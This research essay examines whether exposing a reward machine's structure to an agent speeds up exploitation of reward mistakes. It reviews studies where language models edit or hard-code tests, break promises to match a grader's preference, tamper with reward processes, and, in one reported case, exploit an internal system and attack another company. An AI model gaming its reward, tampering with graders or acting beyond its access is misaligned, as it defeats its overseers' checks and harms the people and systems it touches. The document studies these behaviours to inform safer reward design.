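$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\big)$$

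Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a path $\xi$, and the average is over the paths an agent would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed the written reward. A large $\beta$ means the designer rarely makes mistakes. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probabilities of different $w^*$ given $\tilde w$.

Suppose the designer tested the coffee reward in an office without vases. A designer who doesn't care about vases and one who hates seeing them broken would both be satisfied with the same written reward, so reading it doesn't help the agent tell which one wrote it. If the agent initially assigned a 10% probability to the intended reward including a penalty of 1 for breaking a vase, that probability is still 10% after it reads the written reward.

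The agent's route depends on how it handles this uncertainty. The 8-step route through the vase is worth $0.48 - 0.1 \times 0.73 = 0.41$ on average and the 12-step route is worth 0.31, so an agent that maximises the average breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent instead plans for the worst case among the rewards it considers plausible. In that case, the short route is worth $0.48 - 0.73 = -0.25$, so the agent walks around the vase.

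"Inverse Reward Design" tests the idea in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's environment has only dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of the test environment is lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may walk through the lava, while one that infers the designer's intentions avoids it. In another version, two sensors always agree in the designer's environment, but in the test one of them wrongly identifies lava as a target. The inferring robot goes to a target that both sensors identify.

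A harder version is more relevant to reward machines. The robot has no feature for lava and receives 50 raw measurements for each cell. If the designer's reward is a weighted sum of these measurements, the method works about as well as before. If the measurements first go through a classifier that must label each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods do much worse. The classifier may label some lava cells as targets, and a reward based on its output is then the same for those cells as for real targets. A labelling function does the same kind of sorting before the reward machine receives anything. An agent would therefore need access to more than the labels to reason about what the designer overlooked.

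Exposing the machine could help with this kind of inference, apart from any effect on learning speed. With a black-box reward, walking over the mail cell and breaking an unlisted vase both earn 0. A program that can see the machine and its list of events can tell the two apart. The designer listed mail as an event and gave it no effect on the coffee task, which suggests that the robot may walk there freely. The designer probably didn't consider the vase, since no event mentions it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method would need extending to use this information, because it assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and are weighted sums of known features.

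Their method also makes the agent avoid good surprises. A robot that avoids lava because nobody mentioned it will avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that the agent will have to ask the designer about cases where its uncertainty matters. The coffee robot, for example, might ask whether it may break the vase to save four steps.

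## Does showing an agent its reward help it exploit mistakes in it?

Most learning agents collect the reward as written, without asking whether side effects such as breaking a vase are allowed. An agent that can see the structure of its reward usually learns to collect it faster, so it may also find mistakes in the reward faster.

Take the coffee detector that also fires at the tea machine. Suppose the coffee is eight steps from the office, the tea machine is only four, and the agent has so far delivered only coffee. Then it happens to cross the tea cell, and the reward machine moves to $u_1$. The baseline agent has learned how to act in $u_1$ only along the routes on which it has carried coffee, so it needs many more trips to learn the value of stepping onto the tea cell. Through replay, the CRM agent has already learned how to reach the office from the cells around the tea machine. After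 a few visits, its estimate for stepping onto the tea cell approaches $0.9^4 = 0.66$, compared with $0.9^8 = 0.43$ for picking up coffee.

An agent that has the whole machine might not need to find a mistake by accident if the mistake is in the graph. For example, with its other errors corrected, the earlier coffee and mail machine still gives 0.1 for picking up coffee and returns to its first state when the robot drops it. Camacho and colleagues' value iteration treats every event as one step away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it assigns a value of about 5.0 to picking up and dropping coffee forever, and about 1.1 to completing the errand. A program that planned with these values could aim for the loop before the robot had moved.

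### The case for finding mistakes early

The designer can run the same calculation before training starts. Showing the agent its reward doesn't change the optimal policy, so the baseline is only slower to find the tea machine. If the baseline keeps learning after the robot goes to work, the designer has postponed the problem to a time when it is harder to fix. On this view, a fast learner is a good test of a reward because it reveals mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

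An agent's early discovery of a mistake in its reward is useful only if somebody notices it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) discusses rewards that a neural network learns from human feedback. In an Atari game, an agent trained against a frozen version of such a reward earned more and more of it while its real game score collapsed. When people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct the loopholes the agent finds. A reward machine also stays frozen until its designer edits it, and the agent's reward curve doesn't show when an edit is needed.

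The test also has to last long enough and include whatever triggers the mistake. The detector's error will never show up in an office without a tea machine. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier ones, and had an opportunity to cheat. They often needed several games to discover this opportunity, so a designer who watched only the first game would often have seen honest play. Once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again.

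### An experiment that would decide it

No published experiment appears to compare how agents with and without access to a reward machine exploit mistakes in it. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured how quickly their agents learned to collect the specified reward, not whether the agents exploited mistakes in it.

The experiment would not be hard to run with QR-Max and QR-MaxRM, which share a learning algorithm but differ in whether they have the machine. Both would train in an office with one planted mistake: a rewarding loop in the graph, a vase with no corresponding event, or a detector that registers the tea machine as coffee. A second reward machine with perfect detectors, which neither agent receives, would measure how well each agent does what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for language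 models that write code, with a leaky evaluator that determines the reward and a strict one used only for auditing.

Comparing the agents after equal numbers of steps would show which one exploits the mistake sooner, but an agent may exploit it less only because it has learned less. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts hacks only among the solutions that pass the visible tests, because a language model that fails every visible test has a hacking rate of zero without having shown that it is robust. The equivalent for the office is to compare the two agents when they earn the same specified reward. If they then exploit the mistake equally often, exposure has only sped up learning. If the agent with the machine exploits it more often, exposure has also steered that agent towards the mistake.

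A second stage would test the argument for early discovery. After every training period, a designer would inspect a fixed number of episodes and fix whatever looked wrong. Both agents would then move to a new building and keep learning. The outcome measure would be the damage each agent does there.

I can't predict this with confidence, but the mechanisms suggest that an agent that can see the reward machine should have its largest head start in exploiting the loop, because the loop is written in the graph. The vase doesn't appear in the graph, so seeing the machine could help the agent exploit that omission only by making it learn faster in general.

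### What happened when agents became more capable

The nearest evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID-19 response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In some experiments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. More capable agents often earned more of the specified reward but less of the true one.

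In one traffic task, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. A small network learned to let its car merge onto the highway, which slows the other cars a little. A larger network learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there. Behaviour changed abruptly as networks grew, as it did for four of the nine rewards, so it was hard to predict from the smaller networks.

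These agents differed in ability, but they could all see the same amount of their reward. If seeing the reward acts like extra training, the results support both sides of the argument. In Riverraid, with a reward that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. An agent that learns faster would reach that decline sooner. But a designer who tested only a slow learner would have stopped before the decline and missed the problem.

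More capable agents didn't always do worse. With another flawed Riverraid reward, which encouraged survival and penalised shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more real points.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a policy that people had judged acceptable. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Such checks are too weak to guarantee that a designer will notice when an agent discovers a mistake in its reward early.

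### Visible and hidden tests for language models

Language models that write code allow a more direct comparison, because the tests that grade them can be visible or hidden. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the 349 harder tasks, in the version with one wrong expected value.

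They then compared three levels of access to the tests. When models could read and edit the tests, many cheated. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks and stopped the models from changing the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways.

Part of the drop in cheating under hidden tests follows from the experiment's design, because a model can hardly produce the wrong answer a test expects if it doesn't know what that answer is. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less inclined to do so.

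Factors other than visibility also had large effects. On the easier tasks, changing only the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the harder tasks, where a second test contradicted the first, letting the model stop and flag the task for a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9%.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a larger contrast. OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and made the model more likely to think of doing so. But the second set was also harder and used different software around the model, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

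Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, kept the tasks the same but added protections to the environment, including stricter checks, protected grading files and less access to files in general. Across 13 models, these protections together cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%. Reducing file access alone lowered the rate by 37%. Success on the tasks barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

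Hiding material from the model lowered performance in one study but not in the other, probably because the studies hid different things. Unit tests help a programmer understand what the code should do, so a model without them loses useful information. Thaman mostly removed grader files that weren't needed for the work. A reward machine is closer to the unit tests because its stages and conditions describe the task, so hiding it would remove the benefit the designer wrote it for.

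Agents exploit visible tests less often when they can pass them honestly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents problems with some tests visible and others hidden. On 145 clear problems, each agent hard-coded answers or altered the tests at most 2.1% of the time. On nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers, one agent hard-coded answers to four, another to three and the third to two. Thaman similarly found that all 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the same tasks, although the opportunities to cheat were unchanged.

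### Changing what a model believes about its grader

All these experiments change what the model can do as well as what it knows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed only what the model knows. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

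The models were snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, regardless of what the leaders wanted. In a further test with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained in reward hacking shifted by 86.

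This is the best evidence that knowing the reward can change what a model aims at. The late snapshot broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before reading any documents, but it became far more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Showing a model like this its reward clearly would help if the reward were good, but would be dangerous or, at best, no help if the reward were bad.

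Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) also told models about their grader in some of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. One setting, in which the prompt for a multiple-choice question said that a particular wrong answer would get the most points, had one of the highest exploit rates, but there was no version without the statement for comparison. Their clearest finding is that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the exploit rate by between 32% and 170% in four pairs of open-weight models.

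### How much of this applies to reward machines?

A language model reads a specification as text and can use what it learned from its training data about tests, including how programmers write them and how people get round them. It can therefore work out a shortcut from a description without having tried it. CRM uses the graph only to generate training examples, so it would work the same way if the event "coffee" were called "event 3".

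The language models in the coding tests also had both instructions and tests to follow, and being able to see the tests affected which they followed. A reward-machine learner has only the specified reward. Seeing that reward can't lead it away from the designer's intention, because it never had access to that intention.

Hiding information also has a different effect on an agent that is still training. The models in *ImpossibleBench* had finished training, so hiding a test kept its wrong answer from them. An agent in training receives a number at every step, and this number reflects every mistake in the reward. Withholding the reward machine slows the agent down, but it can still learn to exploit those mistakes.

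Somebody could combine the two cases by giving a language-model agent a reward machine as text and also training it on the rewards. The agent would then have the head start that comes from seeing the graph, and it could also guess where a detector is likely to be wrong. The results for coding tests would be a much better guide to how that agent behaves than any result from the office grid.

### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

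Leike and colleagues distinguish two forms of reward hacking. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, for example by delivering tea when the function counts tea as coffee. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might alter the feedback that trains the reward function, the observations it receives, its code, or the memory where the reward is stored. A better reward function can fix gaming, but tampering calls for better security, because even a perfect reward function doesn't help if the agent can overwrite its output.

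A reward machine's graph mainly helps an agent with gaming, because it shows which events are worth causing. The labelling function can help with both gaming and tampering. An agent that could evaluate the function freely might check every location on the floor plan and find that the tea machine counts as coffee. Exploiting that error would be gaming. If the agent could also control what the camera records, it could use the function to work out which image to feed in, which would be tampering with the observations. The function would likewise help an attacker who wanted to plant false labels.

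Tampering, however, requires a way to change the reward process as well as knowledge of it. Showing the agent a copy of the machine doesn't let it change the process, and neither does giving CRM a list of events after each step. On the *ImpossibleBench* tasks with contradictory tests, Anthropic's models and Qwen3-Coder did at least 79% of their cheating by editing the tests, so making the tests read-only blocked their main method. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, most of which require only read access. A designer who exposes a reward machine should therefore prevent the agent from changing the running copy, its current state or its sensors; this stops most tampering but doesn't affect gaming.

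An agent doesn't always need to know how its reward works to exploit a mistake in it, either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the person judging it. Early systems like this found such tricks more or less by accident.

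### How common is reward hacking now?

By 2026, researchers had found agents exploiting mistakes in their reward in most kinds of system that train on a score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. Not all are harmful, since the same kind of search also produced new strategies in Go. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers forms of exploitation ranging from padding answers with extra words to rewriting tests and tampering with logs.

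How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. Rogero cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one benchmark. The coding company Cursor audited another benchmark and judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known answer in 63% of its successful solutions. The research group Transluce found severe cheating in nearly 2% of real coding sessions. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn against using reported cases to estimate how common the behaviour is, and recommend auditing the visibility of tests as a separate risk.

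There is also no simple trend. *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating in more capable models, except Anthropic's. Gabor and colleagues found no significant change over time. According to Rogero, *SpecBench* (2026) found less hacking in more capable models. Nearly all agents in that benchmark scored almost perfectly on the tests they could see, so only the held-out tests showed how much they differed.

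The most serious case in Rogero's survey also shows the risk of relying on early discovery. OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, and the company didn't notice until the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI then revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days the models found another way to use the same system, and they then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.
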